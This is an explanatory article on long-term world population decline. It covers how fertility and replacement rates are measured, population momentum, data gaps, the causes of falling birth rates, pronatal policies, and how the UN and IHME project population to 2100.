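# World population decline: long-term forecasts and what they imply for food, energy and economic growth

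## How populations peak and fall

Most forecasters expect the world's population to begin a sustained decline later this century. About 8.2 billion people were alive in 2024. The central projection in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* is a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline; other forecasters place the peak as early as the 2050s. This expected decline, called depopulation here, results from low birth rates rather than war, famine or disease. In more than half of all countries, women now have too few children to replace the parents' generation, so the population will eventually shrink unless immigrants make up the difference. The timing and speed of the decline will affect how many people need food, how much energy they use, and how many workers and researchers an economy has.

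Over a year, a population changes by the number of births minus deaths, plus net migration. Net migration is zero for the world as a whole, so the world's population changes only through births and deaths.

### Measuring births

Births per thousand people is the simplest measure of fertility, but it depends on both how many children women have and how many women are of childbearing age. Deaths per thousand people also depend on the population's age structure. Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, points out that Japan has the same death rate as Nigeria, even though the Japanese live about 30 years longer, because a much larger share of Japan's population is old.

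Demographers therefore prefer the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a single year's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. Statisticians calculate it by adding up the births per woman at age 15, age 16 and so on to about 50, all from the same calendar year. No real woman goes through life at these rates, because birth rates will have changed by the time today's 20-year-olds are 40.

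Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself. It is slightly above two children per woman because more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. The Spectator article *The global fertility crisis is already here* calculates the rate from these two factors. In Britain, women have 2.06 births for every daughter and 98% of girls survive to reproductive age, so the rate is 2.06 divided by 0.98, or 2.1. For the world, the figures are 2.08 and 94%, which gives 2.21. Child and maternal deaths in poor countries raise the world's rate, as does the selective abortion of girls in some countries.

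Estimates of the world's replacement rate vary with the data and the date. Gietel-Basten and Scherbov (2019), in *Is half the world's population really below 'replacement-rate'?*, calculated 2.29 children per woman for 2010–15, down from 2.96 in the early 1950s. National rates ranged from 2.06 in Luxembourg to about 2.7 in Nigeria and Chad. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, put the world rate nearer 2.2. The difference from 2.1 is small, but it affects whether large countries count as above or below replacement. In the Indian data that Gietel-Basten and Scherbov used, women were having 2.26 children, which is above 2.1 but just under India's own replacement rate of 2.28.

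### When women postpone births

The total fertility rate falls when women postpone births, even if they have just as many children in the end. Demographers call this the tempo effect. Our World in Data's *Why the total fertility rate doesn't necessarily tell us the number of births* (2025) illustrates it with an invented population in which half the women who had planned a birth in 2023 wait until 2024, except those in their last fertile year, who go ahead. The total fertility rate drops from 2.0 to 1.1 in 2023, jumps to 2.9 in 2024 and then returns to 2.0, but every generation of women still ends up with 2.0 children on average. In Japan, the rate plunged in 1966, a "fire horse" year in which, according to an astrological belief, newborns would bring bad luck. Many couples had their child a year earlier or later.

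A one-year delay in births is easy to spot afterwards, but a slow drift toward later births is harder. Suppose the women born each year have their children when they are a tenth of a year older than the women born the year before were. The births of ten such groups then spread over eleven calendar years, so the total fertility rate is about 1.8 instead of 2.0 for as long as the drift lasts, which may be decades.

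Completed cohort fertility avoids the problem. It is the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years, so the final figure for women born in 1990 will not be available until about 2045.

Postponed births can explain sudden dips in fertility and part of a low rate in any one year, but not a fall in the number of children women have over a lifetime. Postponement once seemed to explain much of the low fertility in rich countries. Bongaarts and Feeney (1998), in *On the quantum and tempo of fertility*, devised a method for removing its effect from annual fertility rates. They found that the underlying American rate had stayed very close to two children for 25 years while the published rate was below replacement, and they attributed most of Taiwan's low fertility since the mid-1980s to timing. Postponement no longer looks like a good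 general explanation. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where completed cohort fertility, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes, has fallen low, it has not recovered. Women had children later in both Sweden and Spain, but Swedish women still had about two each, while Spanish women had fewer.

### The arithmetic of decline

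With a total fertility rate of 1.5 and a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is 1.5 / 2.1, or about 71%, the size of the one before. If a generation lasts 30 years, the population shrinks by 29% every 30 years, or 1.1% a year, and halves in about 62 years.

The general formula comes from what demographers call stable population theory, which describes where a population ends up if its birth and death rates at each age stay fixed and nobody migrates. Vogl gives the long-run growth rate *r* as approximately

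*r* ≈ [ln(*g*) + ln(*s*) + ln(*TFR*)] / *T*

where *g* is the share of births that are girls, *s* the chance that a girl survives to the average age of motherhood, *TFR* the total fertility rate and *T* the length of a generation in years. Growth is zero when the total fertility rate equals 1/(*g* × *s*), which is replacement fertility. Writing *R* for that level shortens the formula to *r* ≈ ln(*TFR*/*R*)/*T*, and the halving time is *T* × ln 2 / ln(*R*/*TFR*). With *R* at 2.1 and *T* at 30 years, it gives the following.

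| Total fertility rate | Each generation as a share of the last | Yearly change | Time to halve | Share left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | −0.5% | 135 years | 60% |
| 1.5 | 71% | −1.1% | 62 years | 33% |
| 1.2 | 57% | −1.8% | 37 years | 15% |

Small disagreements about future fertility lead to large disagreements about future population. Lowering the fertility rate from 1.8 to 1.5 children per woman shortens the time a population takes to halve by more than 70 years. The halving time also depends on the replacement level. If that level is 2.2 instead of 2.1, a population with a fertility rate of 1.5 halves in 54 years. Longer life in old age raises the number of people alive at any moment but does not change the rate of shrinkage, because the formula does not include survival after the childbearing years.

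### Momentum

These rates apply only once the age structure has settled, which takes a long time. A population that has been growing has many more children and young adults than old people. When the young have children, even small families add up to many births, while the few old people account for few deaths. The population can therefore keep growing after fertility reaches replacement, an effect called population momentum.

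A simplified example shows the size of the effect. In a hypothetical population, everyone lives to exactly 90 and nobody migrates. Each generation has been twice as large as the one before, so there are 4 million people under 30, 2 million aged 30 to 60 and 1 million aged 60 to 90. Fertility then falls immediately and permanently to 1.5 children per woman.

| Years after the drop | Under 30 (millions) | 30 to 60 (millions) | 60 to 90 (millions) | Total (millions) |
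|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 120 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Although fertility is far below replacement from the start, the population grows by more than a quarter before it begins to fall, some time between years 30 and 60. If fertility had fallen only to replacement, the population would have risen to 12 million and stayed there. Momentum can also prolong a decline. If fertility returned to replacement in year 120, the population would still shrink by another 31%, to 3.1 million, before stabilizing, because there would be so few young people to have children.

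Real countries have followed much the same course, as Weil (2024) documents in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*. Japan's fertility fell below replacement in 1974, deaths first exceeded births in 2005, and the population began to decline in 2012. Fertility fell below replacement in South Korea in 1985 and in China in 1992, and their populations peaked in 2020 and 2022 respectively. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, part of the Global Burden of Disease project, estimates that deaths typically overtake births about 30 years after fertility falls below 2.1. Immigration can delay population decline for much longer. In Germany, deaths have exceeded births for several decades, but the population has continued to grow.

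The United Nations expects today's youthful age structure to add about 1.4 billion people to the world population between 2024 and 2054, which is 79% of the growth it projects for that period. Falling death rates also delay the peak. In *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, Bongaarts (2009) lists three conditions for natural growth to end: fertility at replacement, mortality that has stopped improving, and an age structure that has adjusted to both. Mortality may never stop improving, which is one reason why populations keep growing for longer than their birth rates suggest.

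A family line can take even longer to shrink below its original size. *The time to decline* (Schoen, 2018) traces a group of newborn girls and all their female descendants, assuming that each woman has on average 0.75 daughters and lives to 85. After 80 years, the survivors and their descendants number two and a half times the original group, because several generations are alive at once. Their number falls below that of the original group only after about 150 years.

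Fernández-Villaverde and Guner offer a quick way to estimate a population's eventual size once momentum has faded. If everyone lives to 85 and annual births stay at their current number, the population will eventually equal 85 times that number. This implies an eventual fall of 61% for South Korea and 49% for Japan. They do not present these figures as forecasts, and for countries closed to migration the assumption of constant births is optimistic, because births keep falling when fertility is below replacement.

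### Ageing

The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people of retirement age, usually 65 and over, for each person of working age, usually 20 to 64 or 15 to 64. Weil reports that the ratio in the euro area was 35% in 2019 and is projected to reach 57% in 2050 if immigration stays at its 2019 level. The ratio is a crude measure because many people over 65 work and many under 65 do not.

In the stylised population, the ratio of the oldest group to the middle one stays at 0.5 for the first 30 years, rises to 1.4 by year 60 and then stays there for as long as fertility is constant. (The levels are exaggerated because the age bands are so wide.) The early decades of low fertility are easy because there are fewer children to support and not yet many more pensioners. Bongaarts calls this interval a demographic dividend. The later burden persists, because a population with constant low fertility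 eventually stops getting older but stays old while it shrinks.

### The demographic transition

Almost every country has gone through, or is going through, a shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, which demographers call the demographic transition. *Population decline*, a review that draws on demography and biology, reports that before this shift, Neolithic women bore four to six children on average and at least half of those children died before maturity, so the population barely grew. Better food, clean water and medicine later reduced mortality. Birth rates usually fell only after a lag, and in the meantime the world's population grew from one billion in 1800 to 2.5 billion in 1950. Growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has slowed since. The transition has been much faster in countries that started it later. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find that the fall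 in birth rates took more than 150 years in the countries where it began before 1870, and about 35 years in those where it began between 1960 and 1990 and is now complete.

Weil argues that nothing in a modern economy keeps births and deaths in balance after the transition, although textbook diagrams tend to end with that balance restored. Thomas Malthus described the mechanism behind the old balance in 1798: more people on the same land meant lower living standards, which meant more deaths and fewer births. Neither link holds in rich countries today. Land limits their output very little, and higher incomes have come with smaller families, as education, city life, state pensions, contraception and new opportunities for women changed what parents wanted. On this argument, fertility could settle at 2.1 children per woman only by coincidence.

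The same mechanism explains why past collapses are a poor guide. World population shrank during the Black Death of the 1300s but then grew again, because survivors had more land each and birth rates high enough to restore the population. Low fertility shrinks each new generation, and no rise in wages or farm size has so far brought births back. Couples limit births deliberately, though many may still have fewer children than they would like. France gave an early sign of the change when its deaths exceeded its births in 1890–92. Weil notes that this was probably the first time this had happened without war or famine in an advanced country able to count its people. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in an abstract quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), judge that humanity probably fell below replacement fertility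 for the first time by 2026.

### From people to demand

One identity connects these head counts to food, energy and materials:

total demand = number of people × use per person

The yearly percentage change in total demand is roughly the percentage change in population plus the percentage change in use per person. With fertility at 1.5, the population eventually shrinks by 1.1% a year, which halves it in 62 years. If use per person grows by 2% a year, total demand still rises and is about 70% higher at the end of those 62 years. If use per person grows by only 0.5% a year, total demand falls by about a third over the same period.

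The identity is true by definition, so it predicts nothing on its own. The difficulty is that the second term, use per person, can change as population changes. People in a smaller population may be richer or poorer on average, older people eat and travel differently, and lower demand can make food and fuel cheaper, which encourages each person to use more.

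## What birth records and censuses show

Any population forecast starts from an estimate of how many children women are having now. For the world as a whole, current estimates are slightly above two. *Human Extinction* (2025) compares three of them: 2.2 children per woman from the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, 2.25 from the United Nations and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. The rate was almost five in 1950. Births per 100 people, a cruder measure, fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*

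About 68% of the world's people live in countries and areas where fertility is below the replacement level of 2.1 births per woman. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) takes this figure from a UN report, *World Fertility 2024*, which lists 131 such countries and areas out of 237. The UN count applies 2.1 everywhere, a shortcut that Gietel-Basten and Scherbov criticise. They put the replacement level in the 2010s at 2.39 in Uttar Pradesh, a poor Indian state where more girls die young, and at 2.09 in richer Kerala. Using each country's own replacement level could only enlarge the below-replacement group, because hardly any country's level is much below 2.1.

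Very low fertility has spread beyond rich countries. The table below combines UN figures from Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* with 2025 rates for four middle-income countries. The 2025 rates are from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's *Terra Incognita* (2026), as summarized by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español in *El mundo se adentra en una crisis demográfica sin precedentes* (2026).

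| Country | Children per woman | Source |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.8 | UN |
| Thailand | 0.87 | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
| China | 1.0 | UN |
| Colombia | 1.01 | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
| Iran | 1.35 | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
| Brazil | 1.52 | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | 1.5 to 1.6 | UN |
| Somalia, Chad | 5.9 | UN |

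The fertility rate is below two children per woman in India and in every wealthy country except Israel, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level*.

The UN's birth figures are partly modelled, and in some countries they have been well above the number of births that officials later counted. The journalist Derek Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that UN demographers predicted 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but the actual number was 230,000. In Colombia, the UN estimated 705,000 births in a year when the national statistical agency counted 510,000, or 28% fewer. Fernández-Villaverde, who drew attention to the Colombian figures, finds gaps of 10% to 20% in many places with reliable records. The UN Population Division still listed its 2024 edition as the latest in autumn 2026, so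 its figures for the most recent years are projections that don't account for births counted since.

### Is humanity below replacement?

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick judge that humanity is probably already below replacement. For 2024, Fernández-Villaverde put the world's fertility rate at 2.18 and its replacement level at 2.21, but both numbers are uncertain by more than the gap between them. The next table compares four fertility estimates with three replacement levels: the conventional 2.1, Fernández-Villaverde's 2.21, and the 2.29 that Gietel-Basten and Scherbov calculated for 2010–15.

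| Estimate of world fertility | Replacement at 2.1 | Replacement at 2.21 | Replacement at 2.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.18 (Fernández-Villaverde) | Above | Below | Below |
| 2.2 (Population Reference Bureau) | Above | Just below | Below |
| 2.25 (UN) | Above | Above | Below |
| 2.29 (US Census Bureau) | Above | Above | Level |

All four estimates are at least 2.1, so the claim holds only if the replacement level is higher. A higher level is reasonable for the world as a whole, but 2.29 is probably too high for today, because the level has been falling. With replacement at 2.21, the claim would be right if the UN were overestimating fertility by only about 2%. The UN itself projects a rate of 2.2 in 2030, which would bring the world to Fernández-Villaverde's replacement level.

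Fernández-Villaverde has given different dates for when world fertility fell below replacement. In May 2024, Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren’t Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* reported his estimate that fertility had fallen to between 2.1 and 2.2 in 2023, already below world replacement. His Spectator article gives the year as 2024. In his 2026 interview with Thompson, he said he was "pretty sure" it was 2023 but that better data might show 2022 or 2024. *Terra Incognita*, from August 2026, says only that humanity is likely below replacement "as of 2026". Three months later, *The Luxury of Children* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) placed the crossing in 2025.

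These differences are less serious than they look, because small errors in the estimates can move the year when world fertility falls below replacement. The UN's world fertility rate fell by 12% in the ten years to 2023, or about 0.03 children per woman a year, so an error of 0.03 in either the fertility rate or the replacement rate moves the date by a year. Published estimates of world fertility differ by 0.11, nearly four years' decline, so the data can't establish the exact year. The population will keep growing after that year because of momentum, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak around 2056.

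*Terra Incognita* also examines whether the decline is one worldwide event or many national ones. The economists fitted a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. The model splits each country's record into a movement that all countries share to differing degrees and a separate national trend. The shared movement peaked in 1978 and has fallen since. The national trends now drive the decline. Of the 236 trends, 219 are negative, and none is levelling off. The model doesn't explain this pattern, and the trends may still level off.

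### Gaps in the records

Most of the uncertainty comes from countries that do not record every birth. *Human Extinction* cites a 2023 assessment of 194 countries, in which civil registration covered 77% of births and vital statistics only 63%. The second figure is lower because some governments do not include all registered births in their statistics. The gap is widest in countries where registration is poor.

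Missing births make fertility look too low, so a small official count is not always better evidence than a larger UN estimate. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming* describes Fernández-Villaverde's analysis of more than 180 countries, from which he concludes that UN estimates are probably too high in many places, though he accepts that demographic data can be fragile. His criticism is strongest for countries with good registration, such as South Korea, and weaker for sub-Saharan Africa, where he concedes that the data are poor. Birth rates there are still high, so errors matter a great deal to the world average. He also suspects that an institution founded amid fears of overpopulation is slow to change its message, but this guess about motives does not bear on whether the estimates are right.

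Where registration is incomplete, demographers rely on household surveys that ask women about all the births they have had. India's Demographic and Health Survey of 2019–21, for example, interviewed women aged 15 to 49. Such surveys reach families that never registered a birth, but many of the women interviewed are too young to have finished having children. Statisticians also need a count of women to turn births into a rate, and an outdated census makes that count uncertain. The fertility rate comes out too high if they miss women of childbearing age and too low if they miss births. India has held no census since 2011, so all recent figures for its population, the largest in the world, are approximate.

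### Completed families

Annual fertility rates also fall when women postpone births, even if they eventually have just as many children. This is called the tempo effect. Geruso and Spears therefore use completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same period have over their lifetimes. This measure doesn't depend on when women have their children, and it determines the size of the next generation.

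Completed fertility has at some point fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries in the Human Fertility Database, which draws on official birth records from mostly rich countries. No later cohort in any of those countries got back to 2.1, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), from Sex, Drugs and Economics. The baby boom after the Second World War is the only large rise in fertility on record, and it followed unusual circumstances.

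This is good evidence against an automatic recovery, but it has limits. The latest cohorts in the data were born in the late 1970s, so a recovery among women now in their twenties and thirties would not show up yet. Many of the 24 countries are European neighbours that went through the same economic and political upheavals, so they are not independent cases. The database also includes hardly any of the middle-income countries where fertility has recently fallen fastest.

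Smaller rises do occur. American women born in 1978 had 2.20 children on average, compared with 1.99 for those born in 1958, though the US average never fell below 1.9 over that period. More recently, the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College finds, each group of American women has had fewer children by any given age than the group before it. The Center considers the gaps so large that it is hard to imagine younger women fully catching up.

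Low fertility can mean that more women have no children, that mothers have fewer, or both. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, separate the two with a simple identity:

completed fertility = *p* × *m*

where *p* is the share of women who have at least one child and *m* is the average number of children those mothers have. When completed fertility falls between an older cohort A and a younger cohort B, the part due to childlessness is

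(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) / 2

and the rest is due to smaller families among mothers. Comparing each country's latest cohort with women born twenty years earlier, they found an average fall of 0.25 children. Childlessness accounted for 0.09 of this, or 38%, and smaller families for 0.16, or 62%. The 2026 article gives almost the same split, with 37% for childlessness.

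The average hides large differences between countries. Applying the formula to Human Fertility Database figures for four of them gives the following.

| Country and cohorts | Completed fertility | Women without children | Part of the fall due to childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1959 to 1979 | 1.87 to 1.48 | 15% to 27% | 66% |
| Poland, 1958 to 1978 | 2.20 to 1.51 | 10% to 23% | 41% |
| Bulgaria, 1957 to 1977 | 2.04 to 1.66 | 2% to 6% | 20% |
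| Ireland, 1958 to 1978 | 2.49 to 2.02 | 13% to 15% | 11% |

In India, Geruso and Spears compared the 48 districts where women born in 1980–84 averaged fewer than two children with the 48 districts where women born in those years had the most. Almost all the women in both groups of districts became mothers, but those in the high-fertility districts had about four children each and those in the low-fertility districts about two. Childlessness explained only 6% of the difference in fertility in the working paper and 9% in the published article.

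In many places, fertility would be below replacement even if every woman became a mother. In 12 of 31 countries, mothers in the latest cohorts had fewer than 2.1 children on average. About 120 million Indians live in districts where mothers also average fewer than 2.1 children and completed fertility among all women is below two. Helping more people find partners and become parents would therefore not be enough to restore replacement fertility in these populations. But childlessness may matter more in future. In the United States, among women too young to appear in these cohorts, first births have fallen faster than later births since the 2008 recession.

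### Why birth rates have fallen

*The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin, 2025) offers a leading explanation for falling fertility. Goldin argues that as women gained education, paid work and reproductive rights, they had more to lose from leaving work to raise children. A mother can keep her career if the father does his share at home, but men often benefit from the traditional arrangement, and a woman cannot be sure beforehand that a partner will keep his promise to help. Some women therefore have no children, and others wait, often too long. On this account, fertility should fall furthest where economic growth was sudden, because women's opportunities there changed faster than men's habits.

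Goldin's evidence is mainly historical. In many countries, women's employment, education and rights improved before births fell, while other suspected causes, such as expensive housing, were less widespread. The timing fits, but much else changed in the same decades. Fernández-Villaverde also notes that American women in 2000 already had contraception, service jobs and much of the independence they have now, yet fertility was around 1.9. He finds its drop to 1.57 since then harder to explain.

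Other explanations emphasise the cost of raising a child. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) lists housing, food, childcare and education, and suggests that many young adults put economic security ahead of starting a family. The pressure seems greatest in East Asia. Revista IDEES describes intense competition over schooling there, which makes a second child unaffordable for many couples. It also points to an unequal division of housework and strong disapproval of births outside marriage. Fernández-Villaverde calls the competition over schooling an educational arms race. He argues that when a university degree no longer secures a middle-class life, parents must pay for more years of education for each child, and young people settle down later.

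Costs are unlikely to explain the whole decline. High house prices make tenants poorer but owners richer, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick observe, so they could either lower or raise births. Kearney and Levine (2025) review the evidence for rich countries in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* and conclude that prices and incomes matter less than what they call shifting priorities. Each generation has had more ways to spend its time and money, and parenthood has become less central to adult life. This idea fits a decline that has continued through good and bad economic times, but priorities are difficult to measure separately from the behaviour they are meant to explain.

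Infertility probably plays a smaller part. About one person in six experiences it at some point, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*, but the rise in childlessness has mostly social and economic causes. People who wait longer to have children are also more likely to have difficulty conceiving.

Any general explanation also has to account for the weakening link between poverty and large families. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent decline in birth rates has been steepest outside the rich world and among women with less money and schooling, where demographers long expected higher rates. Fernández-Villaverde recalls that Guatemala's fertility rate was about 3.9 in 2006 or 2007 and is now below two. In the United States, he says, the rate for Black women fell below that for non-Hispanic white women for the first time in 2024. But the world's highest rates are still in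 very poor countries, and less educated American women still generally have higher birth rates than more educated women, although Kearney and Levine report that the gap has narrowed.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider changing social norms, smartphones and housing, and find that none of them explains the whole pattern. They think smartphones have mainly sped up the decline rather than caused it. They conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself". They suggest that life organised around large institutions and formal qualifications makes a third child expensive and childlessness less of a disadvantage, even where incomes are low.

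A modest change in behaviour can produce a large change in the average number of children per woman, because each woman has a whole number of children. Suppose that out of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three, for an average of 1.8. If half of the 100 women had one child fewer, the average would fall to 1.3. Most of the women in that half would still become mothers, but would stop at one child instead of two, or two instead of three.

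### What pronatal policies achieved

The number of governments with policies to raise birth rates grew from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015, according to Weil. Geruso and Spears conclude that such policies can have large effects on yearly births, but that none has permanently returned low fertility to replacement level.

Romania is the most extreme example. In 1966, its communist government issued Decree 770, which severely restricted abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable. The total fertility rate nearly doubled within a year, then fell quickly as people adapted. *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), quoting Geruso and Spears, compares Romania with neighbouring Bulgaria, which had similar birth rates before and after the policy. Completed fertility in Romania showed no large, lasting rise relative to Bulgaria. A woman who had an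 unplanned child in 1968 could still have the family size she wanted by avoiding a later birth.

The demographer Lyman Stone (2026), in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, disputes this reading. Stone compares Romania with several neighbours instead of one and accounts for women's ages while the rules applied. Women who spent most of their childbearing years under the decree ended up with more children than women in any of the comparison countries, though the gap shrank among later cohorts. Stone also credits the cash benefits and tax changes that came with the decree with raising births. The rate of fifth births rose by 53% between 1966 and 1970, even though women with four children could still get an abortion.

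Stone's comparison tests lifetime effects more directly, because women who were 43 in 1967 had little time left to respond. But it is an informal comparison with an average of neighbouring countries, and it cannot fully separate the effects of the subsidies from those of the coercion. Both sides agree that the effect did not outlast the policy. The decree also sharply increased deaths from botched illegal abortions and the number of children in state care.

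Milder policies have had mixed results. A small baby boom followed Hungary's subsidies, but births have since dropped, and Marginal Revolution suggests that couples may have had children earlier without having more. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, yet annual births have fallen below 30,000 for the first time, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. South Korea's fertility rate has recently risen from the lowest level of any large country, but it will take many years to find out whether families end up larger.

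Governments have had more success in lowering fertility than in raising it. According to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*, Iran's family-planning campaign, which began in the 1980s, contributed to a fall from nearly seven children per woman to under two in less than two decades. Iran reversed its policy around 2006, but its rate is now about 1.35. In China, the "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign of the 1970s promoted later marriage, longer gaps between births and smaller families. The economist Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues, in a study summarised by Sex, Drugs and Economics, estimate that the campaign reduced fertility by almost one child per woman, about 31% of the country's decline before 1980. Most of the effect came from women having fewer children over their lifetimes rather than having them later. Both campaigns encouraged a shift to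 smaller families that was already under way, whereas a pronatal policy has to work against that shift.

Kearney and Levine doubt that modest cash payments can change fertility much, because people base decisions about children on long-term expectations. Stone reasons similarly but is more hopeful, concluding that family support can raise fertility if it stays in place for at least 20 years, and ideally 80. Stone cites France as a country where lasting support raised births, though French women now have only 1.5 to 1.6 children on average.

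## Statistical projections to 2100

Nearly all long-range population forecasts use a method called cohort-component projection. Forecasters divide a population by sex and year of age, then move it forward one year at a time by subtracting deaths, adding births and adjusting for migration. The forecasts differ mainly in their assumed birth rates, which determine whether they project a world population of about ten billion or about seven billion in 2100.

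### A projection step by step

The projection starts with a count or estimate of everyone alive on 1 January, by sex and single year of age. Four steps then give the population a year later.

1. Multiply each group by its chance of surviving the year. The survivors are now a year older.
2. Add the people of each age and sex who moved in, and subtract those who moved out.
3. Multiply the number of women at each age from 15 to 49 by the birth rate at that age, and add up the births.
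4. Divide the births into boys and girls, at about 105 boys for every 100 girls, and multiply by the chance of surviving to the next 1 January. These babies become the new youngest group.

In symbols, the main steps are

*N*(*a*+1, *t*+1) = *N*(*a*, *t*) × *s*(*a*, *t*) + *M*(*a*, *t*)

births(*t*) = sum over all ages *a* of *W*(*a*, *t*) × *f*(*a*, *t*)

where *N* is the number of people aged *a* in year *t*, *s* their chance of surviving the year, *M* net migration, *W* the number of women and *f* their birth rate.

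Suppose a country has 500,000 women aged 30, of whom 99.9% survive the year, and 1,500 more women of that age arrive than leave. It will start the next year with 501,000 women aged 31. If the birth rate at age 30 is 0.1 births per woman, these women will have about 50,000 babies during the year.

The total fertility rate gives a quick check on the births step. Do the Math's *Peak Population Projections* takes 75.62 million women spread over 35 childbearing years, or 2.16 million at each age. With a fertility rate of 1.764, the women have about 2.16 million × 1.764 = 3.8 million babies a year. The estimate is slightly inaccurate because real populations don't have equal numbers of women at every age.

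The United Nations calculates population for 237 countries and areas from 1950 onward, adjusting migration so that it adds up to zero for the world. Falling death rates account for only 19% of the world population growth it expects by 2054. Fertility is the largest source of disagreement between forecasts, but its effect takes time to show. Most of the women who will have children in the next 20 years are already alive, so an error in the birth rate at first affects only the number of young children. From about mid-century, it also affects the number of mothers. The leading forecasts therefore agree until about 2050 and then diverge.

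### How the UN projects fertility

UN demographers divide each country's history into three phases: high fertility, a long decline, and low fertility afterward. Every country has left the first phase, so the demographers model only the other two.

During the decline, the expected fall in fertility depends on how high fertility still is:

*f*(*t*+1) = *f*(*t*) − *d*(*f*(*t*)) + random error

Here *f* is the total fertility rate and *d* is its expected fall in one year. Fertility usually falls fastest soon after the decline begins and more slowly as it approaches replacement. The UN models this with a double-logistic function, which combines two S-shaped curves so that the yearly fall first grows and then shrinks.

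The UN estimates the fertility curves of all countries together, using a Bayesian hierarchical model that treats each country's decline as a variation on a worldwide pattern. A country where fertility has been falling for decades, such as Bangladesh, provides plenty of evidence about its own curve. In Chad, where women still have almost six children on average, fertility has not fallen far, so the forecast relies mainly on what happened in other countries.

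Once the decline is over, the UN uses a different equation:

*f*(*t*+1) = *μ* + *ρ* × (*f*(*t*) − *μ*) + random error

The long-run fertility level *μ* differs between countries, and *ρ*, a number between zero and one, sets how slowly fertility moves toward it. If *μ* were 1.6 and *ρ* were 0.99, for example, fertility would close 1% of the remaining gap each year. A country at 1.0 in 2024 would reach about 1.3 by 2100.

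The estimates of *μ* come from 39 countries and areas where fertility fell below two children per woman and then rose, with the five-year average increasing twice in a row. Their average projected fertility in 2100 is 1.62, with a 95% range of 1.33 to 1.85. Older editions of the UN's forecasts assumed a long-run level of 1.85 for all countries.

South Korea is not among the 39 because its fertility has never risen for long enough. The UN treats its fertility as still declining, but every simulation for such a country eventually switches to the equation with a long-run level. The timing of the switch varies between simulations.

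### What the prediction intervals mean

The UN simulates 2,000 possible futures for each country, with different paths for fertility, life expectancy and migration, and calculates the resulting population in each. The central projection, called the medium variant, uses the average fertility path. It puts the world population at 10.2 billion in 2100, and 95% of the simulated totals lie between 9.0 and 11.4 billion.

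The world's population peaks before 2100 in about 1,600 of the United Nations' 2,000 simulations, which gives a probability of about 80%. The United Nations expects the peak between the mid-2060s and the end of the century.

The UN treats errors in its fertility forecasts as correlated among countries that share a border, a region or a colonial past. If it treated them as independent, forecasts that were too high for some countries would often offset forecasts that were too low for others, and the world total would look more certain than it is. The UN also allows for errors in past fertility estimates, but not for errors in the starting population.

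The intervals also depend on the model being correct. They show how much outcomes could vary if fertility follows the two equations, the second of which always moves fertility toward a level estimated from countries where it has risen. A decade ago, the UN put the chance of a peak this century at about 30%. The rise to 80% in ten years is a reason not to treat the current figure as precise.

### The other main forecasts

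The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle bases its forecast on two causes of falling fertility, girls' schooling and access to modern contraception. It projects both for each country and uses their past relationship with fertility to estimate how many children women will have. Projected fertility falls as schooling and contraception spread, and nothing in the method makes it recover afterwards. In the 2020 forecast, the world's population peaks at 9.7 billion in 2064 and falls to 8.8 billion in 2100, when 183 of 195 countries have fertility below replacement.

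IHME also forecasts completed cohort fertility and derives yearly fertility rates from it. Hedgeye's *newswire* (2020), an investment newsletter, considers this an improvement on the UN's approach because completed fertility is much steadier than yearly fertility.

IHME originally forecast that world fertility would be 1.66 births per woman in 2100. A 2024 update, *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, lowered the forecast to 1.59. Modelling the causes of fertility change lets researchers estimate what would happen if, say, schooling spread faster. But they also have to forecast schooling and contraception, and the link with fertility may change. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that fertility has recently fallen most among less educated women, which suggests that schooling explains only part of the decline.

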